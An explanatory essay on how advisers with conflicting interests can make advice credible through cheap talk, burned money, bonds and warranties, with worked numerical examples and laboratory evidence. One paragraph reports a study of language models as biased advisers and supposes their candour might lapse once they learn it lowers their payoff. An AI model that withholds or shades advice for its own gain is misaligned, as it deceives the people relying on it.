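# Bonds, warranties and costly signals from advisers with partly different interests

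## What advice can convey by words alone

People often take advice from someone with a stake in what they do next. A mortgage broker may earn more on an expensive loan, a doctor may gain by prescribing one drug over another, and a salesperson on commission earns nothing when the customer leaves without buying. Each knows something the client would like to know, but the client has a reason to doubt what they say. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They have studied how much a client can learn from talk alone, and what changes when the adviser backs the advice with something such as a deposit at risk or a guarantee to the client.

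The adviser is the informed party, who recommends, and the client is the uninformed party, who decides. Most papers call them sender and receiver. The state is the fact that determines the best decision, and the adviser knows it or has evidence about it. The adviser's bias is the gap between the decision the adviser wants and the one the client would want with the same information. Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be proved. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that advisers who can prove how good their news is will do so, starting with those who have the best news, until the client can read silence as bad news. Advisers limited to cheap talk cannot prove their news, so the client learns nothing from silence.

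An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for the adviser and one for the client, such that neither would gain by changing strategy alone. In every state, the adviser sends the message that leads to the decision the adviser likes best. The client doesn't know the state but knows how the adviser chooses messages, and so draws the correct inference from each message and decides accordingly. The adviser therefore never fools the client on average. When their interests conflict, the harm is that some information never reaches the client.

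Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the client learns nothing from the adviser's messages and ignores them. The adviser then has no reason to make the messages depend on the state, so the client is right to ignore them. Sobel points out that this equilibrium exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Since talk can always fail in this way, the theory is about when it can also convey information.

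### An adviser with a small constant bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard answer. In its model, known as the Crawford–Sobel model, the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the client's decision is also a number. A typical decision is how much to spend on a public project. Both sides want to spend more when the need is greater, but the adviser always wants to spend somewhat more than the client does.

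An adviser whose interests partly differ from the client's cannot credibly report the exact state. Suppose the adviser wants a decision 0.05 higher than the client would choose, and the client takes every report at face value. An adviser who sees 0.40 will report 0.45 to get the decision they want. If the client expects this and subtracts 0.05, the adviser will report 0.50, and each further correction will lead to more exaggeration. The adviser can instead report an interval. If the only words available are "low", "middle" and "high", moving up one word raises the client's decision by a large amount, so an adviser who wants only a small increase may prefer to use the accurate word.

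The boundaries of the intervals follow from a short calculation. Let every state be equally likely, let the client's loss be the squared distance between the decision and the state, and let the adviser's loss be the squared distance between the decision and the state plus x. The client answers each word with the midpoint of its interval. Now take an adviser whose state lies exactly on the line between two intervals. This adviser must be indifferent between the two words, since otherwise advisers just to one side of the line would switch. The adviser's favourite decision is the boundary plus x, so the two midpoints must lie equally far from that point:

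(lower interval's length) / 2 + x = (upper interval's length) / 2 − x

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by the amount 4x. When x = 0.05, this amount is 0.2, so three intervals that add up to 1 must have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533.

| Message | States it covers | Client's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

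The adviser who sees 0.40 and wants 0.45 now chooses between 0.300, which is 0.15 too low, and 0.733, which is 0.283 too high. The adviser does better by saying "middle", which is also true. Dean (2017) derives the three-interval case in the same way, from the adviser on the boundary, in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. A fourth interval does not fit, because even if the first had no length, the other three would need lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than the whole range.

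Within an interval of length L, the client's squared error averages L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. Adding L³/12 over the three intervals gives a mean squared error of about 0.016. A client with no information would choose 0.5 and have a mean squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, so three words remove about four-fifths of the error. The vagueness also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is the client's error plus x², or about 0.018 here. If the adviser reported the state exactly and the client believed the report, the adviser would lose only 0.0025. Before learning the state, the adviser would therefore prefer to be bound to exact honesty, but cheap talk provides no way to do this.

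An adviser with a smaller bias can convey more. In this uniform case, the maximum number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which 2xN(N − 1) is below 1. That gives seven intervals at x = 0.01 and two at x = 0.12, while at x = 0.25 and above only babbling is possible. Sobel and Crawford proved the general result for a wide class of preferences. Under further assumptions, they also showed that before the state is known, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist. They gave a counterexample to those statements and repaired the proof, so the theorem still holds.

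The theory is less firm about which equilibrium people will reach. At x = 0.05 there are three equilibria: babbling, two intervals (cut at 0.4) and three intervals. Sobel's survey describes a test called "no incentive to separate", which an equilibrium fails if an adviser in the lowest state would rather have the client know the state. That adviser wants a decision of 0.05, but the client would choose 0 if the state were known. The client chooses 0.067 with three intervals, 0.2 with two and 0.5 under babbling. Only the first is closer to 0.05 than 0 is, so only the three-interval equilibrium passes. This is a reason to expect that equilibrium, but it doesn't prove that a client and adviser meeting for the first time will reach it.

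In laboratory experiments, people acting as advisers tend to reveal more than the equilibrium allows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) notes this pattern and reports a stronger form of it in language models. The researchers told eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. The models mostly announced the state plus their own bias. A client who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Instructions to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Yet when the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the stronger ones often named a correct interval, so inability does not explain their candour. It looks more like a habit, and a client has no assurance that the habit will survive once the adviser learns that candour lowers its payoff.

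### A commission whenever the client acts

The Crawford–Sobel adviser wants a low decision when the state is low, but many advisers want the same decision whatever the state. We can compare the remedies using a client who is considering a single project. If the client acts, she gains 1 if the project is good and loses 1 if it is bad. If she doesn't act, she gets 0. The adviser earns a commission c = 0.3 whenever the client acts.

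In version A, the adviser knows the state, and the project is good with probability 0.4. Without advice, acting is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to the client on average, so the client stays out. If the adviser recommended only good projects and the client believed the recommendations, the client would gain 0.4 on average and the adviser would earn 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Cheap talk achieves none of this. If saying "act" made the client more likely to act, the adviser would say it about every project, since the commission is the same for good and bad ones. Hearing it therefore leaves the probability that the project is good at 0.4, so the client ignores the advice and both sides get 0. More elaborate messages would not help either. Sobel gives the general argument that when the adviser ranks the client's decisions in the same order in every state, the client makes only one decision in equilibrium, because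 an adviser whose message led to a less preferred decision would switch messages. Here that decision is to stay out, because a client who always acted would lose 0.2 on average.

In version B the adviser does not know the state and has only a confidence p, the probability the adviser assigns to the project turning out well. This confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 0.8 and is accurate, so six in ten projects with p = 0.6 turn out well. The average is again 0.4, so without advice the client again stays out. Acting on a project with confidence p is worth 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 0.5. That happens three times in eight, with an average confidence of 0.65 and an average value of 0.3. Honest advice would therefore bring the client 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.1125, and the adviser would coincidentally earn the same amount in commission. But an adviser with p = 0.1 wants the client to act just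 as much as one with p = 0.8, so every adviser recommends acting and the client ignores the recommendation.

Cutting the commission to 0.01 would change nothing in either version. In the Crawford–Sobel model a smaller bias permits finer advice, because the adviser's favourite decision moves with the state. The adviser on commission has the same favourite in every state, and any positive commission, however small, is enough to make the recommendation worthless. (The argument leaves out conscience, which matters in practice, as the experiment described below shows.)

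### Saying which of two, when "whether" is hopeless

An adviser who always wants a sale can still give useful advice about what to buy. Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, give the example of a seller with two products, each of a quality anywhere between 0 and 1, and a buyer whose alternative to buying is worth a random amount in the same range. Without advice, each product has an expected quality of 1/2, and the buyer buys half the time. If the seller says which product is better, the expected quality of that one rises to 2/3, as does the chance of a sale, while the expected quality of the other falls to 1/3. The buyer can believe the seller because praising one product lowers the buyer's estimate of the other, so a seller who earns the same on both gains nothing by naming the wrong one. The buyer also benefits by making a better choice.

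The same thing works with the projects of version A. Suppose the client can take at most one of two such projects, each good with probability 0.4 independently of the other. The adviser earns 0.3 on either, so has no reason not to name the better one. The named project is bad only if both are, which has probability 0.36, so taking it is worth 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 on average, and the client takes it. The advice now has value, but the adviser still doesn't warn the client when both projects are bad, and names one anyway. A client who knew both states would make 0.64 on average.

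Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some credible comparison exists for any adviser whose preferences are known to the client and do not depend on the state, even one who cares far more about one subject than another. In their example, a news network wants its audience to take two scandals seriously, and gains four times as much from the first as from the second. In equilibrium, the audience raises its estimate of the first scandal only slightly when the network plays it up, and raises its estimate of the second much more when the network plays that one up, so the two messages are equally attractive to the network. For an adviser whose gains add up in this way, talk can reveal almost everything along all but one of the dimensions on which the adviser has information, which means it can reveal nothing about the single project, since that has only one dimension.

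In 2011, Chung and Harbaugh tested comparisons of this kind on 80 students for *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts*. Half played consultants and half played clients. One of two projects was worth $10 to the client and the other nothing, and only the consultant knew which was which. The client could also take an outside option of random value. When the consultant earned $8 whichever project the client chose, clients accepted 79% of recommendations. Without advice, a predicted 50% of clients would have chosen one of the projects.

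The researchers then paid consultants $10 for project A and $5 for project B. Consultants falsely recommended A in 41% of the cases where B was better, and falsely recommended B in 13% of the cases where A was better. Clients accepted 45% of the recommendations for A and 77% of those for B. In theory, purely selfish consultants would recommend A every time. Because A paid twice as much, the two recommendations would be equally attractive to them only if clients accepted A half as often as B, and that happens only if consultants always recommend A. Chung and Harbaugh attribute the difference to an aversion to lying that varied from student to student. Of the 40 consultants, 7 lied at least 80% of the time when lying could earn them more, and 8 lied less than 20% of the time. Clients were too suspicious. Given how often consultants actually lied, a client indifferent to risk should have accepted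 68% of the recommendations for A.

Two further treatments show that equal commissions do not guarantee honest advice. In one, a consultant was equally likely to have equal or unequal commissions, and the client could not tell which. Consultants with equal commissions then falsely recommended B 51% of the time when A was better, apparently to avoid seeming swayed by commission. In the other, commissions were equal but B was worth only $5 at best, and consultants falsely recommended the client's likely favourite, A, in 62% of cases. The evidence is limited because Chung and Harbaugh treated each of the four sessions as a single observation, and every group went through the treatments in the same order, so some of the later behaviour may reflect learning. Clients still benefited from the advice, making about $27 on average over the four treatments, compared with $20 if they had ignored every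 recommendation.

For a single project, where comparison does not help, an adviser has four main ways to back advice with more than words. The adviser can burn money, which means visibly bearing a cost whose size does not depend on whether the advice is true. The adviser can post a bond, a sum B that goes to a third party if whoever judges the advice finds that it failed. The adviser can offer a warranty, such as a refund, which is a promise to pay the client in that event. Finally, the adviser can commit before learning the facts, by making a promise that someone will enforce even when the adviser would gain by breaking it.

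## Burning money to be believed

*Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning* (Karamychev and Visser, 2016) gives brand advertising as an example of burned money, because the ad's content matters less than the fact that the firm paid for it. It also mentions a lobbyist who goes out of their way to reach a member of parliament. An adviser with a bad project can burn as much money as one with a good project, so it isn't obvious why burning it should make either more believable.

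The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly signal can tell people apart. Employers in his model cannot see which job applicants are able. Able applicants show it by getting an education that is costly but useless, as de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, summarise the model. The signal separates the two kinds of applicant when two conditions hold:

- cost to the able ≤ reward to the able
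- cost to the less able ≥ reward to the less able

Suppose an employer's good opinion is worth 1 to every applicant, and a year of education costs an able applicant 0.5 and a less able one 1. Any course lasting between one and two years then separates them, because only the able gain by taking it. If a year cost everybody 1, only a course of exactly one year could separate them, and both kinds of applicant would be indifferent about taking it. Separation is still possible with equal costs if the reward differs. If the good opinion is worth 2 to the able and 1 to the others, any course lasting between one and two years again separates them.

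Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, calls a signal discriminatory when its cost depends on what the adviser knows. Burned money is non-discriminatory, because a given sum costs every adviser the same. It can therefore convey information only if some advisers gain more than others from being believed.

### The price of full revelation

Advisers in the Crawford–Sobel model meet this condition. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1998; journal version 2000) lets them burn money as well as send free messages. With equally likely states, squared losses and a bias of x = 0.05, as before, raising the client's decision from 0.3 to 0.6 is worth 0.06 to an adviser who sees 0.5 and 0.18 to one who sees 0.7. If getting that increase requires burning 0.1, only the second adviser will do it.

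The same reasoning gives a price for every state. Suppose that burning b(z) convinces the client that the state is z, so the client chooses z. An adviser in state t who tells the truth gets a decision that is x too low. Exaggerating by a small amount d brings the decision closer and cuts the adviser's loss from x² to (x − d)², a gain of about 2xd. To remove the temptation, the amount burned must rise by 2xd as well. It starts from zero in the lowest state, so

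b(t) = 2xt

Large lies do not benefit the adviser either. With this schedule, the total loss from claiming z in state t is x² + 2xt + (z − t)², which is smallest when z = t. The client can therefore infer the exact state from the sum burned, without any message from the adviser. At x = 0.05, the adviser burns nothing in state 0, 0.04 in state 0.4 and 0.1 in state 1. The average amount burned is x, or 0.05.

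| Equilibrium at x = 0.05 | Client's average loss | Average amount burned | Adviser's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full revelation by burning | 0 | 0.05 | −0.0525 |
| Cheap talk with three intervals | 0.016 | 0 | −0.018 |
| Babbling | 0.083 | 0 | −0.086 |

Burning money can achieve full revelation, but the adviser would prefer three-interval talk. Full revelation leaves the client 0.016 better off and the adviser 0.034 worse off, so the client could not make up the adviser's loss even by handing over the whole gain. The adviser still prefers full revelation to babbling here, but would prefer babbling if the bias were above 1/12. At x = 0.3, for example, where cheap talk conveys nothing, the adviser would get −0.39 from full revelation and −0.173 from babbling. Burning can always reveal the information when talk fails, but it is most expensive when the bias is large, which is also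 when talk is least useful.

### Words and burned money together

An adviser can also use words in low states and burn money in high ones. At x = 0.05, suppose three words cover the states from 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.9, and above 0.9 the adviser burns money to reveal the state exactly. In state 0.9, the adviser must be indifferent between using the third word, which leads to a decision of 0.65, and burning money to get a decision of 0.9. The sum burned therefore starts at 0.0875, and it rises to 0.0975 in state 1. The adviser's average payoff is about −0.0245, better than under full burning but worse than under plain talk.

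Austen-Smith and Banks claimed that any cheap-talk equilibrium can be extended in this way without losing any of its words. In their proof, they shorten the first interval and assert that every later boundary then moves down, which leaves room at the top. This happens in the example, where the boundaries fall from 0.133, 0.467 and 1 to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. But Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (final version 2007), found that they had not accounted for how moving a boundary also changes the client's decisions on both sides of it. The later boundaries therefore need not fall in general.

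The original theorem holds under a regularity condition that the uniform case satisfies. Without the condition, Kartik proved a weaker version, in which burning replaces the top interval and the adviser has one fewer message. Full revelation is still possible without the condition, because burning can replace the single interval of the babbling equilibrium.

Kartik also showed that, outside knife-edge cases, letting the adviser burn money can't make influential cheap talk possible where it was impossible before. Talk is influential if two messages that come with the same burned sum lead to different decisions. The exception arises when an adviser in the lowest state is exactly indifferent between the decision the client would make knowing the state and the one the client would make knowing nothing. In the uniform case this happens at x = 0.25. At x = 0.3, the adviser can still reveal the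 state fully by burning money, but the accompanying words add nothing. Austen-Smith and Banks's earlier counterexample was not an equilibrium, because advisers in states from 0.15 to 0.2 would have gained by switching to another message.

These results assume that the adviser can burn as much as the schedule requires. Kartik proved the original paper's conjecture that as the amount an adviser can burn shrinks to zero, every equilibrium approaches one of pure cheap talk. Any states that are still revealed exactly are near the bottom. In the uniform case, suppose the adviser exactly reveals a state t above x. An adviser in state t − x wants the decision t, and so would gain at least x²/4 by being mistaken for an adviser in state t. The adviser in state t must therefore burn at least that much. At x = 0.05, an adviser who cannot burn 0.000625 cannot exactly reveal any state above 0.05.

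Because there are so many equilibria, it matters which one people would reach. In the three-interval equilibrium, the adviser in state 1 gets a decision of 0.733 but wants 1.05, and would pay up to 0.098 to prove that the state is 1. A client who sees an unexpected sum burned may well conclude that the state is very high, which gives this adviser a reason to burn. Kartik's longer working paper applies formal tests of such inferences. The usual test rules out little, but a stronger one eliminates every pure cheap-talk equilibrium unless the limit on burning is small. The option to burn could therefore leave the adviser worse off. Kartik advises caution because the stronger test assumes a lot about the client's reasoning. As the limit on burning shrinks to zero, the same test selects the cheap-talk equilibrium with the most intervals, again under the regularity condition.

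### The adviser's best mix

Karamychev and Visser looked for the equilibrium that gives the adviser the highest average payoff. Full revelation is never the best for the adviser, whatever the distribution of states and for any adviser preferences of the general Crawford–Sobel kind, as long as the client's loss is quadratic. (The adviser here chooses only among equilibria. A promise to burn that binds before the adviser knows the state is a different case, which a later section takes up.)

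In the uniform case, advisers can gain by being vague. Suppose that, starting from full burning at x = 0.05, all advisers with states between 0.4 and 0.6 instead send one message and burn the same sum. The client then chooses 0.5. The adviser at 0.4 wants 0.45, so decisions of 0.4 and 0.5 are equally good for this adviser, and the common sum must equal the 0.04 this adviser was already burning. The average amount burned across the interval falls from 0.05 to 0.04. Advisers in the interval lose 0.0033 on average from the vagueness, which leaves a net gain of 0.0067, and nobody outside the interval has a reason to change. For an interval of length L, advisers inside it burn L²/4 less on average and lose L²/12 from the vagueness. Longer intervals reduce burning more, until the amount burned reaches zero.

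With quadratic losses and a uniform distribution (or any other with a log-concave density, as many familiar bell-shaped curves have), the adviser's best equilibrium reveals no state exactly. Burning money can still help by moving the boundaries between words or by allowing one more word. In the uniform case, it improves on the best cheap talk only when x is below 1/22, or about 0.045. At x = 0.05, therefore, the adviser does best by using three words and burning nothing.

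Karamychev and Visser work through two smaller biases. When the bias x is 0.042, cheap talk supports three intervals, and a slightly smaller bias would allow a fourth. The adviser does best by burning about 0.0055 in the second of four intervals, which cover 0 to 0.066, 0.066 to 0.176, 0.176 to 0.504 and 0.504 to 1. This lowers the adviser's average loss from 0.0157 to 0.0156, and the client's from 0.0140 to 0.0132. When x is 0.04, cheap talk already supports four intervals, but the first is only 0.01 long. Burning 0.002 in the second lets the adviser lengthen the first to 0.035. As the bias falls further, ranges with burning alternate with ranges without it. The pattern is the same for someone who cares about both sides' payoffs, provided the adviser's payoff gets more than a third of the total weight.

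The conclusion depends on how the client responds to vague advice. Karamychev and Visser also consider a client who suffers a large extra loss whenever the decision is higher than the state, such as an official caught unprepared by events (the lowest state is the most dangerous here). If told only that the state lies in some interval, this client chooses the bottom of the interval. Vague advice then never raises the decision, and the adviser's best equilibrium becomes one in which burning money fully reveals the state.

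### When the adviser always wants the sale

Burning does much worse in version A of the running example, where the adviser earns 0.3 whenever the client acts. Suppose the client acts only if the adviser recommends the project and burns a sum K. An adviser with a bad project will stay silent only if K is at least 0.3, and an adviser with a good project will burn K only if it is at most 0.3. So K must be exactly 0.3, the whole commission. As with the one-year course, the signal costs both advisers the same and earns them the same, so the only sum that can separate them leaves both indifferent between burning it and staying silent.

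If advisers burn 0.3 for every good project and for no bad one, the client makes 0.4 on average, as under honest advice. The adviser burns 0.12 on average and earns nothing, as under cheap talk. But an indifferent adviser has no particular reason to behave this way. In other equilibria, advisers also burn the commission for a fraction r of bad projects. The client then makes 0.4 − 0.6r, and still has a reason to act until r exceeds two-thirds, the point at which the gain reaches zero. A small mistake about the commission also destroys the signal. If the adviser actually earns 0.31, burning 0.3 is worthwhile for every project, and if the adviser earns 0.29, it is worthwhile for none. Version B has the same problem, because the commission doesn't depend on the adviser's confidence.

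Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, gives the general result for an adviser with transparent preferences, meaning preferences that the client knows and that do not depend on the state. Burning money lets such an adviser persuade the client in many more situations, but the adviser must burn all the profit from the resulting decision and never gains more than cheap talk could provide. Barton also proves that small private quirks in the adviser's preferences generally prevent any communication if they are unrelated to the state.

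A small motive that does depend on the state can help. Suppose the version A adviser dislikes recommending a bad project as much as losing 0.01. Burning any sum between 0.29 and 0.3 then separates good projects from bad ones, and the adviser keeps at most 0.01 on each good one, an amount equal to that dislike.

The gain from burning money can be larger when there are several possible states. Barton's example is a broker who earns a fee on the volume of trade, advises on a portfolio, and slightly dislikes lying. For the broker to tell the client truthfully whether a particular asset is the best, both answers must be worth the same to the broker. With talk alone, the broker can lower the value of an answer only by making it vaguer, and an aversion to lying limits which answers can be vague. By burning part of the fee, the broker can lower the value of an answer and still keep it precise.

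### What people do in the laboratory

De Haan, Offerman and Sloof tested burning with 220 students in Amsterdam. In each of 45 rounds, an adviser saw a state between 0 and 10, then sent a number from 0 to 10 and chose how many points to burn, up to 100. The client saw both and made a decision between 0 and 10. Each player received 60 points minus a squared loss, and the adviser also lost whatever they burned. Three treatments had biases of 1, 2 and 4, or x = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the scale used above. All three are too large for burning to appear in the adviser's best equilibrium. Players met at random within groups of ten, and each treatment had six groups. The figures below come from the last 20 rounds, when players had experience.

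| | Bias 1 | Bias 2 | Bias 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of state and decision | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Same, predicted by the best cheap-talk equilibrium | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Advisers who burned something, states below 2.5 | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Advisers who burned something, states above 7.5 | 31% | 38% | 42% |

Advisers relied mainly on words, and clients learned more from them than the theory allows. Most advisers exaggerated moderately, and those with high states claimed the maximum of 10. Because they could not claim more, some of these advisers also burned money, but far less than full revelation requires. At a bias of 1, full revelation requires burning at least 15 points in states above 7.5, and almost everyone who burned anything there burned 2.5 or less. In the best-fitting model that the researchers compared, advisers dislike lying and never burn money, so the model cannot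 explain the money that advisers with high states did burn.

Small sums still made a difference. Among messages above 9, each point burned went with 0.54 less exaggeration at a bias of 1, and clients discounted the message by 0.52 less. At a bias of 4, exaggeration fell by 0.15 per point burned but clients' discount fell by only 0.09, so they responded too little to the burning. Advisers with states above 7.5 earned more when they burned something, 56.3 points against 55.7 at a bias of 1 and 7.9 against 5.5 at a bias of 4. Advisers chose whether to burn, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't may explain part of the earnings gap. The tests are also weak, with only six groups per treatment, and the gap is significant at the 5% level only at a bias of 4.

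To check whether the students had simply failed to see how burning could work, de Haan and colleagues ran a fourth treatment, with a bias of 1, in which advisers could communicate only by burning money for the first 20 rounds. The amount burned soon rose by about 1 point for each unit increase in the state, and later by 1.1, whereas full revelation requires 2. Once advisers could also send free messages, they gave up burning even though they understood it, and the increase per unit fell to about 0.1 points within ten rounds and to almost nothing afterwards.

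### When imitation becomes cheap

Many real signals are more like education in Spence's model than like burned money. A careful written application impresses an employer because a weaker applicant would find it harder to write. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models what happens when stronger and weaker applicants can both buy help from an AI system and the employer cannot see who did. The help saves the weaker applicant more effort, so it narrows the difference in effort that the signal depends on.

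Suppose that being thought able is worth 1 to every applicant, and each unit of quality in a letter costs an able applicant 0.8 and a less able one 1. A letter of quality 1 is just good enough to deter imitation, and it costs the able applicant 0.8. Now suppose AI help, sold at cost, reduces these unit costs to 0.45 and 0.5. Deterring imitation then takes a letter of quality 2, which costs the able applicant 0.9. Each unit costs much less, but proving ability costs more, because the total depends on the ratio of the two unit costs. As that ratio approaches 1, the letter becomes burned money, and the able applicant must give up the entire reward, like the version A adviser who burns the entire commission.

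The signal can also fail completely. Less able applicants save more from a subscription, so they buy one first. Over some range of quality, they can then improve a letter at lower cost than able applicants who still write unaided, so a slightly better letter is no evidence of ability. In one of Vaccari's examples, 80% of applicants are able, the subscription costs about 0.35 and using it is free. Able applicants would gain 0.2 if the employer recognised them, but they would have to spend another 0.335 on the letter for that to happen. They therefore send the same letter as everyone else, and the employer learns nothing from it.

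Competition between sellers of the same tool brings prices down to cost and restores separation, but better tools don't always leave people better off. In one of Vaccari's examples, two rival sellers can improve their tools, and the required quality rises from 0.458 to 0.535. Total spending on letters and tool improvements rises from 0.264 to 0.289, while the employer learns exactly what it did before. That total is still lower than if everyone wrote unaided.

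These results come from a model with two levels of ability, and their size depends on the numbers chosen. Vaccari cites evidence consistent with them. Galdin and Silbert (2025) and Cui and colleagues (2025) found that written applications had become less informative, and Cui and colleagues also found that employers were turning to work histories instead. The model includes a similar alternative, a supervised work trial that AI cannot do for the applicant. If the trial is long enough to deter imitation on its own, able applicants can prove their ability without the letter.

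## Bonds forfeited when a recommendation fails

A defendant awaiting trial in the United States can often go home by pledging assets that the court will keep if they fail to appear. *The Bail System*, an economic study of the practice, describes such a bond as the typical procedure and says a professional bondsman may post it. The pledge costs nothing to a defendant who comes to court. Burning the same sum would give the defendant no reason to come, because the money would be gone either way.

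An adviser's bond works the same way. The adviser deposits a sum B along with a recommendation to act. If the client acts and the project turns out badly, the deposit goes to a third party. Otherwise, the adviser gets it back. An adviser with confidence p therefore expects the bond to cost (1 − p)B. With B = 0.6, that is 0.12 when p = 0.8 and 0.54 when p = 0.1. In Kartik's terms the bond is a discriminatory signal, so it can separate good advice from bad even when every adviser gains the same amount from being believed. This assumes that someone checks every outcome without error and that the adviser can afford the bond. A later section drops both assumptions.

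### An adviser who knows the state

In version A of the running example, an adviser who recommends a good project earns the commission of 0.3 and gets the bond B back. Recommending a bad one brings 0.3 − B, which is a loss if B is above 0.3. With a bond that large, the adviser recommends only the good projects, and the client follows the advice and gains 0.4 on average. The adviser earns 0.12 on average and never forfeits the bond. Burning money could also bring the client 0.4, but the adviser earned nothing.

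The sum burned also had to match the commission exactly, but a bond can be much larger than necessary. A bond of 1 deters bad recommendations for any commission below 1, and an adviser who knows the state loses nothing by posting it. If the bond is too small, such as B = 0.25, a bad project still earns the adviser 0.05, so the adviser recommends everything and the client ignores the recommendations.

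The babbling equilibrium still exists, but the bond makes it fragile. If there is even a slight chance that the client will act on a recommendation, an adviser gains by recommending a good project and loses by recommending a bad one, so the recommendation becomes worth following.

### From law enforcers to advisers

The standard economic model of a posted bond comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. They considered preventing bribery among law enforcers by paying them rewards or requiring them to post bonds. Later economists applied the model to employees who might shirk or steal. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, calculate the bond needed to prevent shirking by dividing the worker's gain from shirking by the chance of being caught. If shirking is worth $50 and the employer catches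 one case in ten, the bond must be at least $500. The version A adviser gains 0.3 from a bad recommendation and is certain to be caught, so the bond must be at least 0.3.

Akerlof and Katz note that employers rarely ask for such a bond in advance. Some economists had argued that employers don't need to, because a worker whose wages start low and rise later also has something to lose. Rasmusen (1992), in *An Income-Satiation Model of Efficiency Wages*, describes a version in which the employer pays so well that workers fear losing the job. Akerlof and Katz found that with rising wages, the amount at stake takes time to build up, and the worker gains by shirking until it reaches the size of the required bond. In their basic model, a firm that cannot collect bonds does best to pay each worker, at the end of the career, a premium equal to the missing bond. The exceptions include workers for whom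 dismissal carries a heavy stigma. An adviser who hopes to earn fees for years is in a similar position to a worker with rising wages. A newcomer with few prospects has little to lose by giving bad advice, whereas a deposit puts money at risk from the first recommendation.

It also matters who receives the forfeited money. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) points out that an employer who keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to accuse honest workers. Giving the money to charity, as baseball teams do with players' fines, removes the direct gain, but an employer could still threaten to give away a worker's bond unless the worker accepted lower pay. A client who judges the advice could threaten the adviser in the same way, so the adviser is safer if the judge is someone who wants nothing from either of them.

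### An adviser who may be wrong

In version B the adviser has only a confidence p, spread evenly from 0 to 0.8. Recommending a project brings the commission c for certain, and loses the bond with probability 1 − p. The adviser therefore recommends when c is at least (1 − p)B, which means when

p ≥ 1 − c/B

The right-hand side is the cutoff, k. A bond of 0.3 or less gives a cutoff of zero or below, so the adviser recommends every project. As the bond grows past 0.3, the adviser drops the least promising projects first.

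The client's gain follows from the cutoff. The adviser recommends a share (0.8 − k)/0.8 of all projects, with an average confidence of (0.8 + k)/2. Acting on a project with confidence p is worth 2p − 1, so acting on an average recommendation is worth k − 0.2. Multiplying the two gives

client's average gain = (0.8 − k)(k − 0.2) / 0.8

The client will follow the advice only if k is above 0.2, which requires a bond above 0.375. A bond between 0.3 and 0.375 stops the adviser from recommending the worst projects, but the client still ignores every recommendation.

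| Bond | Lowest confidence the adviser recommends | Share of projects recommended | Share of recommendations that fail | Client's average gain | Adviser's average earnings after forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 69% | 47.5% | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 35% | 0.1125 | 0.034 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 12.5% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

At B = 0.6, the adviser breaks even at a confidence of 0.5, just as the client does, and she gets the full 0.1125 that honest advice would bring. The same method works for other stakes. A client who gains G from a good project and loses L from a bad one breaks even at a confidence of L/(G + L), and the adviser's cutoff equals this when

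B = c(G + L)/G

With G = L = 1, the right bond is twice the commission. If a bad project would cost the client 3 instead of 1, the right bond is four times the commission. The bond depends on the commission because it only has to offset the adviser's incentive to recommend too often, so it can be well below the client's possible loss.

Small errors in estimating the adviser's commission do the client little harm. If the commission is 0.31, a bond of 0.6 gives a cutoff of 0.483, and the client's gain falls only from 0.1125 to 0.1122. Large errors matter more, and a bond that is too small is worse for the client than one that is too large by the same amount. Her gain is 0.034 with a bond of 0.4 and 0.093 with a bond of 0.8. The adviser's earnings fall steadily as the bond rises, so the adviser would choose a smaller bond than the client would. A later section discusses who chooses the size.

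An honest adviser in version B sometimes forfeits the bond. With B = 0.6, the adviser recommends exactly the projects that the client would want, yet 35% of them fail. For each recommendation, the adviser earns 0.3 and forfeits 0.21 on average, so the bond can leave an honest adviser with little income. A single forfeit also doesn't show that the adviser gave bad advice.

Abramowicz and Ayers (2010), in *Compensating Commitments*, propose a way to return this cost without weakening the incentive, which is for the person who posts the bond to sell the right to any forfeit in advance. In their example, someone who wants to lose thirty pounds in a year has a 10% chance of success without a commitment and a 40% chance with $10,000 at stake. A buyer should pay almost $6,000 for a 60% chance of receiving $10,000. The dieter keeps this payment whatever happens, so still loses $10,000 by failing.

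The version B adviser could sell the forfeits in the same way. A bond of 0.6 costs an average of 0.079 per project, counting projects the adviser doesn't recommend. A buyer who paid that amount before the adviser looked at each project would break even, and the adviser would again earn 0.1125 on average with the same cutoff of 0.5.

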